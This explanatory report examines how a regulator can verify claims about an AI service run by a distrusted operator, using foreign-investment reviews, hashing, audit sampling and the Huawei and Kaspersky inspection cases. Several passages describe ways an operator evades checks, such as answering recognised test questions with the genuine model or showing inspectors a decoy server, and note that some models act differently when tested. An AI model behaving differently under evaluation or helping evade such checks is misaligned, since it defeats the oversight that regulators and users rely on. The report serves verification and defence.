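# Verifying that an AI system run by an untrusted party behaves as claimed

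## Background: foreign-investment reviews and the parts of an AI system

Verifying an AI system means checking whether it matches what the party running it claims. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI service over the internet, run by a company whose owners are in a rival country. The company says that a particular model answers the staff's requests, that it trained this model on medical literature, and that nothing in the service favours the owners or their government. A health regulator must decide whether to believe these claims, but by default it sees only the answers the hospitals receive.

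In this example, the company is the operator, which runs the system and makes claims about it, and the regulator is the verifier, which wants to check those claims. The operator has made separate claims about which model is running, how it was made and what it does in use. Good evidence for one claim may do nothing to support the others.

Governments faced a similar decision long before AI services existed, whenever a foreign owner they distrusted bought a business that mattered to national security. They could forbid the purchase, but often they allowed it on certain conditions and then had to check whether the owner complied.

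### How a foreign-investment review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from 1975, conducts US foreign-investment reviews. The Treasury chairs it, and its other members include the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Congress set out its powers in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). It mainly reviews mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control is defined broadly as the power to decide important matters affecting the business, even if no one uses that power. CFIUS can also review smaller investments in companies that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor would gain non-public technical information, a board seat or a say in substantive decisions.

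These powers apply to transactions. A foreign company that only sells Americans access to a model on its own computers abroad has bought nothing, so CFIUS would seem to have nothing to review. So for AI services in general, the committee is more useful for its experience with conditions than as a ready-made regulator.

Most companies file voluntarily, although some deals require a filing. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, the committee has 45 days for a review after a full notice and can take up to 45 more for an investigation. Its staff assess the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences, which are roughly what the buyer might want to do, what about the business would let the buyer do it, and how bad the result would be. CFIUS may then clear the deal, with or without conditions, or refer it to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can prohibit the deal or order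 the buyer to sell.

Under the U.S. Code, the President can act against a foreign buyer without proof of wrongdoing. Credible evidence that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security" is enough if other laws do not provide adequate protection, and courts cannot review the finding. A company under suspicion therefore gains little by pointing out that it has not been caught doing anything wrong, and has to offer something that makes the risk tolerable.

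CFIUS usually offers a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the parties accept security conditions so that the deal can stand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example in *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024): if the worry is that a foreign investor will gain access to sensitive data, CFIUS might require the US company to put access controls on certain information systems.

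Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS may enter into an agreement only if it determines that the agreement resolves the national security concern. In deciding this, it must consider whether there is good reason to expect that the terms will work, that the company can comply with them "in an appropriately verifiable way", and that the government can monitor and enforce them.

Congress wrote these as matters to consider. CFIUS states them more strictly on its website, listing them among the things it must determine before using its mitigation authority.

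Access controls do fairly well on this test. They keep the investor's staff out of a database, a log records who opened it, and an inspector can visit and test the controls. A promise that a medical chatbot will never favour its owner's products would also be effective if the operator kept it, but it is far from obvious what a log would record or what an inspector would check.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the violation, and the threat of it does not deter an operator who expects its deception to stay hidden. If a party breaks an agreement, CFIUS can impose penalties, negotiate a plan to fix the breach or seek an injunction in court. It can also reopen a closed case if a party gave it false or misleading material information, or if a party materially breached the agreement and no other remedy is adequate.

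John Demers, a Justice Department official, raised a harder objection in remarks that a law firm summarised in *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*. In his view, even the most carefully written agreement fails if the government cannot trust the signatory to comply. He had in mind companies owned by a distrusted government, companies in countries without the rule of law, and companies that their government could compel to break the agreement. Taken strictly, this would rule out conditions in the cases where the government most wants them. But checking can partly replace trust, and a verifier who could check every term would not need a trustworthy signatory. The force of the objection therefore depends on how much a verifier can establish without the operator's goodwill, which for AI systems is largely a technical question.

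US policy has meanwhile moved away from long-running supervision. In the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies, President Trump announced an end to "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which include China and Russia. Under the memorandum, agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can complete within a specific time. This approach works for selling a building or removing equipment, but it suits an AI service badly because an operator can replace a model overnight, so a check completed in March proves little about what is running in June. The shift is incomplete, because the measures that CFIUS gives as examples for 2025 still include annual reports and independent audits.

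Three arrangements recur when governments let a distrusted owner keep operating. The first is code escrow or code inspection. In escrow, the company deposits its source code (the human-readable text of its programs) with a neutral holder, and in inspection, it lets outsiders read and test the code. The second is a third-party monitor, an outside firm, usually paid by the company, that checks compliance and reports to the government. The third is data localization, which keeps data, and sometimes computers and staff, inside the country. The committee's examples for 2025, which are not presented as complete, include monitors and US-only facilities but not code deposits or inspections. The plan for the video app TikTok combined all three.

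### What an AI system consists of

The core of an AI system is a model, which is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines model weights as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output in response to inputs.

A toy spam filter shows what a weight does. The filter takes two facts about an email, the number of exclamation marks and whether the sender is in the address book (1 for yes, 0 for no), and computes a score:

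score = 0.5 × exclamation marks − 2 × known sender

The weights are 0.5 and −2, and the filter treats any score above zero as spam. An email from a stranger with four exclamation marks scores 2 and goes to the spam folder. The same email from a friend scores 0 and gets through. A large language model does broadly this kind of arithmetic with billions of weights. The weights are in layers, and the results of one layer become the inputs of the next, with some further simple operations in between.

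Training is the process that sets the weights. Suppose a thief takes over the friend's account and sends real spam with four exclamation marks. The filter wrongly scores it 0. A training step would adjust both weights slightly to reduce the error, perhaps to 0.6 and −1.9. The score would then be 0.5, and the filter would catch the email. Language models usually start by learning to predict the next piece of a text. This first stage, pre-training, repeats such adjustments over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

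Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. A developer might continue training a general model on radiological images, or reward it for answers that people prefer. The scale can be tiny compared with pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model. This difference matters a great deal to a verifier because a large pre-training run is an industrial undertaking that is hard to conceal entirely, whereas a small fine-tuning run could take place on a few machines, and the size of the resulting file need not reveal it.

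It also makes "the weights" ambiguous. NTIA notes that there are pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints (copies that developers save partway through training) and weights of fine-tuned models. A claim that a service runs a certain model is too vague to check until the operator says which of these weights the service uses.

Inference means running the trained model on a request. The computer combines the model's weights, which normally stay fixed, with the user's text and produces an answer piece by piece. Many services choose each piece partly at random, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. If a regulator asks the hospital chatbot the same question on Monday and Tuesday and gets different replies, that alone does not show that the operator changed the model.

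Users rarely deal with a bare model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the model from the system that a developer builds around it, and gives GPT-5 and ChatGPT as the example: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. For a verifier, the important parts of the surrounding software are these:

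- **System prompt:** text that the operator places ahead of the user's request, typically out of the user's sight, with instructions on how to answer.
- **Filters:** programs that detect and block certain requests or answers.
- **Tools:** search engines, databases and other software that the model can call on, together with the code that connects them to it.
- **Routing:** the rule that decides which of several models receives a given request.
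- **Updates:** later changes to any of this, including further fine-tuning and new reference data.

Each of these parts lets the operator change what users get while telling the truth about the weights. The hospital service might run exactly the model the company named, but one added line in the system prompt could instruct it to recommend the owner's drug whenever two treatments are equally good. A search tool could leave out unfavourable studies. A router could send the regulator's questions to the named model and everyone else's to another.

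### Hashes and commitments

Many of the technical methods for checking such claims rely on cryptographic hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash alone. Even a small change to a file produces a hash with no visible resemblance to the original one. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character hash that begins 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello".

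In a commitment, an operator uses a hash to fix its choice of file before revealing it. For example, on 1 March the operator publishes the hash of its weights file and keeps the file secret. In September it hands the file to an inspector, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, this is the file that the operator committed to in March. The operator can protect its trade secrets for six months but cannot swap the file without the inspector noticing.

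A bare hash protects a secret only if outsiders cannot guess the secret. If an operator commits to the answer "yes" or "no", anybody can hash both words and see which hash matches. The standard remedy is to attach a long random string to the answer before hashing and reveal both later. Weights that exist only inside one company are too long to guess, but if a company is secretly using a model that anyone can download, an outsider could identify it by hashing the public file and comparing the hashes.

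A hash also can't show whether a change to the weights is harmless. It changes completely if an operator alters one weight out of a hundred billion, or if the operator stores the same weights with fewer decimal places to save memory. A match shows only that the inspector was given the expected file, and the computers that answer the hospitals' requests may be running a different one.

### Why ordinary software checks do not carry over directly

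In a conventional program, a programmer has written down what the computer should do. If a medical records system copies the files of defence ministry employees to a server abroad, some line of the source code causes this. The line may be well disguised among millions of others, but a reviewer with enough time and skill can hope to find it and work out what it does, even if the condition that triggers it never comes up in a test.

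Part of an AI system is still open to this kind of review. Filters, routing rules and the code that connects tools are ordinary software, and a system prompt is ordinary text. The program that performs inference is ordinary software too, but reading it tells a reviewer very little about the answers. The same code loads the weights, does the arithmetic and returns the result whether the model behaves as claimed or has been corrupted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody writes out by hand how such a model should do its tasks. The model learns this from data during training, and researchers still understand little about how it works internally.

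The toy filter may make weights seem easier to interpret than they are in a large model. Anyone can see what the filter's −2 is for, because it multiplies a named quantity. In a large model, most weights multiply intermediate quantities that arose during training and that nobody named. An inspector could have every weight and still be unable to identify the ones that make the chatbot prefer a certain drug.

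This opacity is partial. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites methods that locate and edit specific factual associations in a model's weights, and research in which a single direction in a model's internal representations controlled whether it refused requests. But the paper cautions that successful edits do not show that a language model can infer meaning from another model's weights without training. It also notes that a language model used to inspect weights may correctly guess which dataset produced them by drawing on its general familiarity with public datasets, so a correct guess is not by itself evidence that it understood the weights.

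For ordinary software, testing and code review support each other. Checking a model depends much more on testing, which may not be enough. Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it has become more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real deployment. An operator who wants to deceive makes this worse by choosing the conditions for the bad behaviour. The regulator's testers would have to find the right drug, the right sort of patient and perhaps the right wording, and a few thousand questions cover very little of what hospital staff might ask.

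## What it means to verify a claim about an AI system

When the hospital company says that its service behaves as claimed, it is making at least four separate claims:

- **Identity:** these particular weights answer the requests.
- **History:** the company trained the weights on this data by this procedure, and did nothing else to them.
- **Conduct:** in use, the service always does a certain thing or never does another, such as favouring the owner's drugs.
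- **Completeness:** no other model, copy or channel exists outside the record that the company has handed over.

Each claim can be true when the other three are false:

- **Only identity is true.** The weights with the published hash answer every request. But before publishing the hash, the company secretly fine-tuned them on the owner's marketing material. The service therefore recommends the owner's drug, and an undeclared connection sends a copy of each conversation abroad.
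- **Only history is true.** The company trained the named model exactly as it said. But an undeclared, cheaper model answers the hospitals, and that one favours the owner's drug.
- **Only conduct is true.** The service treats all drug makers alike. But it runs on a different model from the named one, the company trained the named model partly on stolen patient records, and an unlisted copy works for the owner's army.
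- **Only completeness is true.** The company has two models and has listed both, along with every machine and connection. But it misstates which one the hospitals use, what it trained them on and how they treat the owner's drug.

Evidence about how an AI system behaves is of little use without evidence that the system in use is the one that was tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits a safety finding into the claim that a tested system had a certain property and the claim that later users are dealing with the same system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. The model's name did not change, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

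A model's training history is a weak guide to its behavior. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that keep verifiable records of training, concedes that simply knowing whether a model went through reinforcement learning (training by reward) may not be very useful until researchers better understand how training methods affect safety.

Completeness is hard to establish because there is no file to hash and no answer to examine. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines its safeguards as independent verification of the correctness and completeness of what states declare about their nuclear material. But the IAEA acknowledged in a 2002 booklet that the system had until recently focused mainly on declared material. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite a comprehensive inspection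 agreement. The agency told the United Nations General Assembly in 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests accounting for chips, which take up more space than stored files and have fewer other uses than electricity. Its analysis covers only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. A hospital service could be much smaller than that, and a secret fine-tuning run almost certainly would be.

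### Disclosure, testing and promises

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) defines verifiability as the ability to establish independently that an AI artifact is what its producer claims, and finds that trained models do not meet this standard today. Transparency alone does not make a claim independently verifiable, because the verifier still has to find out whether the information the operator provides is true.

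Asking the service which model it runs does not solve this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues used system prompts to tell three models that they were Meta's LLaMA. Identifying the models by asking them then became much less accurate. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) also mentions locally run models that wrongly identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude, so a wrong name does not prove that the operator is lying.

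Evaluation measures only the system being tested. As Baker and colleagues point out, a verifier could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about a hidden model that needs testing. Conversely, an operator may verifiably comply with a technical rule that does little to address the original worry. A promise backed by penalties gives the operator a reason to comply, but it is not evidence that the operator has complied.

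### False acceptances and false alarms

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an operator whose claim is false. In the hospital case, patients would keep getting biased advice, now with the regulator's approval, and the regulator would probably stop investigating. A false alarm occurs when a check flags an operator whose claim is true. An honest company might then lose its contract or have to reveal trade secrets to investigators. Frequent false alarms also help dishonest companies dismiss a real detection as another mistake.

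The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability. The agency keeps this probability low to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate.

Low false-alarm rates are harder to achieve for language models because honest operators run the same weights in different ways. They choose how much randomness to allow, whether to penalise repetition and what default system prompt to add, usually without documenting these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that allows for such differences. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. For each answer from the service, the auditor calculates how surprising it would be if the copy had written it, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look unusual.

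The company tried this on 26 apparently honest services, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. A regulator who audited the service with that rate every month, using fresh questions each time, would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

False acceptances were sometimes a bigger problem. In simulations of a provider that replaced 10% of its answers with those of a similar model, a 200-question audit detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the settings. One substitute, the claimed model's previous release as served by its own developer, was almost never detected under ordinary user settings, even with 400 questions.

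A verifier can always reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations, or the reverse. Reducing both takes more questions or better evidence. The verifier can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm leads only to a request for clarification or a closer inspection than if an alarm leads to shutting the service down.

### Four kinds of operator

Every check relies on something that the operator has not tampered with, and a more determined operator may tamper with it. It helps to rank operators from careless to state-backed.

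A careless operator means no harm but keeps poor records. It might update a filter and forget to tell the regulator. Published hashes and change logs help a lot because this operator does not falsify them, although even labels provided in good faith can be inadequate. Ristea and Mavroudis studied an identifying code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. They made 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and concluded that none of the names, including the dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, referred to a stable enough configuration.

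An operator that lies to save money might, for example, send some requests to a smaller model under the advertised name. Its logs can't be trusted, but it has to cheat often to save much, which makes random checks more likely to catch it. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe the same pattern in online storage in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*. A company that deletes customers' data to resell the space must delete a lot of it, while a company hiding an accident may have lost only a little.

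A deceptive operator plans around the check to get the result it wants. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions, answers them with the genuine model and answers all other questions with a cheaper one. An operator could also tune a new version of a model to give the old version's answers to the questions it expects from a verifier. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that the verifier might then miss the change even with unlimited queries.

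Random checks of the computation itself are harder to evade, but they can also fail against this operator. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the operator commits to its intermediate results. The verifier then checks a random chain of these results against the committed weights of the claimed model. In experiments, the check always caught an operator that had run a model that behaved very differently from the claimed one. But the chance of detection is very low when the operator manipulates a language model's output in subtler ways, without using a different model. Anchuri and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

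A state-backed operator also controls the building, the machines and the staff. It could show inspectors a genuine server while a different one handles the hospitals' queries, or tamper with the chips that are supposed to report what they are running. Baker and colleagues suspect that the security features of current AI chips can be hacked. They also note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Adding one hidden line to a system prompt might involve only two or three people.

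### How many checks are enough

Verifiers can rarely check everything, so many methods rely on samples. Suppose the operator mishandles a fraction f of requests, and a check catches a mishandled request with probability d. If the verifier picks a request at random, the check finds a violation with probability fd and finds nothing with probability 1 − fd. If the checks are independent, the probability that n of them all find nothing is (1 − fd)^n. The probability of at least one detection is therefore:

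1 − (1 − fd)^n

Take a company that mishandles one request in a thousand, and a check that never misses (f = 0.001, d = 1). A thousand checks detect the problem with a probability of about 63%, and it takes 4,603 to reach 99%. Rarer violations need proportionally more checks:

| Share of requests mishandled | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
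| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.001% | 69,315 | 230,258 | 460,515 |

For comparison, the IAEA calls a detection probability of 90% "high" and 50% "medium" when it plans its samples.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of requests, unless the sample is a large part of that total. A big service therefore needs only a small fraction of its requests checked, but a clean result can still miss many violations. If the hospitals send a million requests a month, 4,603 checks could all come back clean even if several hundred answers were mishandled.

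The value of d may also be far below 1. If two treatments are equally good, recommending the owner's drug looks reasonable, and only a pattern across many answers would reveal the bias. With d = 0.1, it takes about 46,000 checks to reach 99% in the one-in-a-thousand case.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If each check had a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, 4,603 checks would flag an honest operator 99% of the time. Noisy tests such as *API-TAIL* therefore set a threshold of more than one suspicious answer before they flag an operator.

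A hostile operator can most easily break the assumption that checks are independent. Suppose the company uses the wrong model during 1% of hours. A thousand checks scattered at random over the year would almost certainly catch it. A thousand checks within one randomly chosen hour have only a 1% chance of catching it, because they all succeed or fail together. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by making some visits unannounced or on random dates.

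If the operator can tell checks from ordinary use, the f in the formula becomes the share of *checks* that the operator mishandles. An operator who recognises every check can make f zero, and then no number of checks will detect the misbehaviour. If the operator recognises 99% of the checks and behaves properly on those, the chance of detection with 4,603 checks falls from 99% to about 4.5%. The wording of the questions or the internet address they come from could reveal the verifier, although Baker and colleagues add that recognising tests may be difficult. Some models also act differently when tested, even if the operator does nothing to cause it.

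One remedy is for the verifier to choose which requests to check only after the operator has answered them all and committed to a record of each answer. The operator can't give those requests special treatment because nobody has picked them when it answers. But this method depends on the record being complete, since the verifier can't sample a request that the operator left out.

It also does little to detect violations that are rare and carefully chosen. Suppose the company mishandles only five of the month's million requests, all about the treatment of one government minister. For samples from a limited group, the IAEA uses the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the sample size, N is the size of the group, D is the number of defective items and β is the accepted probability of missing them all. With β = 0.01, the verifier would have to check about 602,000 requests. A verifier that writes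 its own test questions will miss the violations if it never thinks to ask about the minister, however many questions it asks.

### What one must still trust

Every verification method requires the verifier to trust some person or device, so an assessment of any method should identify which ones. Here, a verifier "trusts" a person or device only in the sense that the check could give the wrong result if that person lies or that device fails.

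*Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, is unusually clear about what it trusts. It treats the agents, their tools and the network as untrusted, but it trusts the recording software and assumes that the processor and storage work correctly. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a hospital that runs an agent on its own computer. But if an untrusted operator owns the computer, that operator controls the parts the design relies on.

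The same question reveals weak points in the other checks. The audit in *API-TAIL* needs a genuine copy of the claimed model, and the scheme of Anchuri and colleagues needs a commitment to the right weights. Sampling from a record requires a random choice that the operator cannot predict or influence.

The answers also depend on who the verifier is. A US regulator might accept a US chip maker's signature on a report, while a Chinese regulator might consider it worthless. Operators have to trust verifiers too, because a verifier with access to the model's weights could steal them. Baker and colleagues therefore favour running the verifier's tests on protected hardware that reveals little more than a pass or fail.

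The strength of a check also depends on how its trusted parts are combined. If a monitor chooses the requests and a chip signs the record of the answers, the operator may be able to defeat the check by corrupting either one. The operator has to corrupt both if each can detect a violation on its own.

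## Source code escrow and code inspection

Governments that distrust a foreign supplier often ask to see its source code, since reading a program seems the most direct way to learn what it does. For an AI system, source code inspection would cover the ordinary software around the model but not the weights. The UK has inspected one Chinese company's code since 2010, and for several years it published detailed reports on what its inspectors could and could not establish.

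### Three arrangements called escrow

Escrow in the strict sense protects a customer against losing its supplier. For example, a company that sells software to hospitals might deposit the source code with a neutral holder, who releases it if the company goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The hospitals can then pay someone else to maintain it. The deposit proves very little about the company's honesty, because the holder usually has no reason to read the code. It may also be out of date or incomplete, and nobody will notice unless the holder tries to build the program from it.

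A deposit can also serve as a reference copy. The holder keeps a dated copy of every version, so investigators can check after an incident what the company had deposited. This works like a published hash, except that the holder has the whole file. It proves what the company deposited and when, but not that the company ever ran that code.

In a standing inspection, outsiders read and test the code while the company continues to develop it. They can prove that a particular flaw exists but not that there are no others, although a long and competent search that finds nothing is some evidence that none remain.

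Security agreements have mostly used inspection. According to Fortune (2018), companies with government contracts commonly let outsiders inspect their code for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Under the UK's arrangement with the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei, the inspectors also had a reference copy, because they kept the source code in their own building. The plan for TikTok gave the US company Oracle a similar reviewing role. Release after a supplier's failure is mainly a commercial safeguard, but it could help a government keep software running after expelling a foreign supplier. A company could also deposit model weights in any of these ways.

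### Matching source code to the running program

Programmers write source code, but computers usually run a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Inspectors prefer to read the source because binaries are very hard to read. However, a company could give them clean source code, then secretly add ten lines before compiling and shipping the program. Even if the inspectors understood every line they were given, they couldn't be sure how the shipped program behaves.

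Build matching is meant to close this gap:

1. The company hands over the complete source code, the build instructions, and the exact versions of the compiler and of any outside software that goes into the program.
2. The inspectors install these tools on a clean computer and build the program themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one that the company released. The simplest way is to hash both files.
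4. They, or a customer they trust, check that the equipment in use contains this same binary.

The third step is simple only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same file. Many builds are not reproducible. A compiler may write the current time into the binary, for example. If the company built its program at 14:02 and the inspectors build theirs at 15:30, the hashes will differ even though every instruction is the same. Folder names and the order in which the compiler processes files can have the same effect. Developers can make a build reproducible by setting these details in advance, if they are willing to.

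If differences remain, inspectors can try to explain each one. This is a weaker check because someone has to judge whether each difference is harmless, and a backdoor may need only a small difference.

Even if the two binaries match exactly, the inspectors still have to trust the compiler. A corrupted compiler supplied by the company can insert the same hidden instructions into both binaries, which will then still match. If the compiler is trustworthy, a match means that whatever the inspectors learned from the source code applies to the binary, but the program may still be unsafe.

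### The Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei and the UK government had agreed that the centre would examine Huawei equipment that British phone companies used in important networks.

The centre's independence rested on an odd mixture of arrangements. Huawei owned and funded it, as the telecoms news site Commsrisk points out, but it answered to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Its roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. Under the terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report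 2021* (2021), GCHQ could decide if the board's members disagreed.

The government also paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year. The auditors found no major problem, but they repeatedly noted late deliveries from Huawei. In 2020, Huawei was late in delivering hardware for six of the nine requests. The Board was satisfied that the delays had not harmed the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

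The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". A year later, the Board said it could offer only limited assurance. The inspectors could not trace the code they read to the programs in British networks, and existing support for important third-party software in Huawei's products was due to end in 2020, often before the products reached the end of their lives.

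According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020), the inspectors first tried to match a build to its source code in 2011. They could not, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The inspectors had therefore worked from incomplete code for years, and the annual audits of their independence would not have corrected this.

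Evaluators at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had the full source code but still struggled to match their builds to Huawei's. They aimed for what the HCSEC Oversight Board called binary equivalence, a weaker standard that allows some differences. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes build computers that still contained files from earlier builds, and outdated compilers that could produce different results from the same source. By early 2018 the evaluators and Huawei had made the build of one product repeatable, but no British phone company could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The centre and the NCSC decided that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch.

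Results soon improved. The centre verified eight product builds in 2019, and Huawei supplied eight matching builds in 2020. Huawei promised to extend this to the official releases of all its network products sold in the UK from December 2020. But the NCSC doubted that the progress would last, because Huawei still treated matching builds as a special project for the UK and its normal process did not produce them.

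The code itself was poor. One of the inspectors' examples was Huawei's handling of OpenSSL, a widely used free library that encrypts network traffic. When someone discovers a flaw in such a library, developers have to replace every copy. One release of Huawei's 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. A later release had only 6 full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In 2018 the centre told the phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues across Huawei's products.

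The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further in his response, wrongly saying that the Board's report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The same report warned that nobody could be confident that the source code the inspectors had examined was the code used to build the programs in British networks.

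Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported in 2020, but in its last public report, which covers that year, the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

In July 2020, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. Its review followed new US restrictions on products made abroad with American technology. Huawei had already begun replacing American components because of earlier sanctions, and the inspectors knew much less about the redesigned hardware because their expertise was tied to particular products. The National Cyber Security Centre feared that the new restrictions would prevent it and the inspection centre from providing sufficient assurance about some products.

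The government has not published the Board's annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. The public therefore can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise on matching builds.

### Kaspersky's offer and the US refusal

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offered inspection to win back customers. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned federal agencies from using its products over alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Fortune (2017) reported that the company responded by promising an independent review of its source code and three "transparency centers". The first opened in Zurich in 2018. Kaspersky now lists 13, although it has closed the one in the US. Visitors can read source code, software updates and threat-detection rules. They can also compile the software and compare it with the public version.

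The centres offer much of what the Banbury inspectors needed, but few people seem to have used them for anything comparable. Tech Economy's *Kaspersky opens three new transparency centers* (2022) reports over 25 visits in about four years. Banbury, by comparison, had about 40 people working on Huawei's products all year. The most popular option at Kaspersky's centres was an overview of the company's practices with no code review, and the Rome and Utrecht centres offered only this when they opened.

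Kaspersky also denies access to any intelligence or law enforcement agency that can carry out cyberattacks. This is reasonable, since such an agency could find flaws in the source code and exploit them. But the rule would probably exclude GCHQ, and a government's best code reviewers often work for such agencies.

Kaspersky's *A shield of trust* describes a much stronger arrangement that the company later offered the US government. An outside reviewer, reporting to a local regulator, would check new code and new detection rules. In the strictest version, no new code or rules would reach customers until the reviewer had approved and signed them. The reviewer would have the full history of the source code and a copy of Kaspersky's build system, and could use them to compile the software independently and compare the results. Kaspersky would also process customers' data locally and restrict access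 from abroad.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) stopped new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September. The department used a power that covers sales of foreign technology and services, so the case is more relevant to AI services than a CFIUS review, which requires an investment.

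The department's main objection was that Russian law can compel Kaspersky to help the security services, which the company did not dispute. The software has deep access to customers' computers, and the department gave several ways in which Russia could exploit this:

- **Malicious updates:** Kaspersky could send harmful code to selected customers. The proposed reviewer would make this considerably harder, at least if the harmful code did not look like an ordinary mistake.
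- **Missing updates:** Kaspersky could delay or withhold the rule that detects a certain piece of malware, leaving some customers exposed. A reviewer who approves updates can't inspect one that never arrives. Comparing Kaspersky's rules with those of its competitors might reveal some gaps, but companies also miss threats innocently.
- **Inside knowledge:** Kaspersky's scanning shows which computers run which software, and the company often learns early about flaws in that software. It could pass this information to Russian hackers without changing any of its own code.

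Code review therefore covers only the first of these well. Processing data locally might help with the third, but the department found that employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have technical access under the proposed changes to US operations and staffing.

Kaspersky complains that the US punished it for a theoretical risk and that the department ignored its proposal. In a statement, it blamed the geopolitical climate (Kaspersky, 2024). The department says that it considered the measures both individually and together, but its detailed reasons are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how carefully it considered them. It also set a very high standard. When it discussed the risk to Americans' data, it objected that none of the measures was "completely effective", a test that the UK's arrangement with Huawei would have failed every year.

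But a clean record would not have resolved the department's main concern, because even an honest company can later receive an order from its government. Inspection can show what a company has done so far and perhaps block some of what it might do next, but it can't remove that government's power over the company.

### Four assumptions behind code inspection

The argument for inspection is that a program is probably safe to use if reviewers find nothing wrong in its code. This assumes that the reviewers have all the code, that this code is what runs, that they can understand it, and that nobody changes it between reviews. A hostile company can defeat the inspection if any one of these assumptions is false.

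Inspectors need to know whether the code they were given is complete. Build matching, which compiles that code and compares the result with the deployed binary, is a good test because a missing file usually makes the build fail or produces a different binary. But it doesn't cover anything the program loads later. An AI operator could pass the check on its inference software and then load any weights or system prompt it liked. Inspectors would need to treat those files as part of the system and check them separately.

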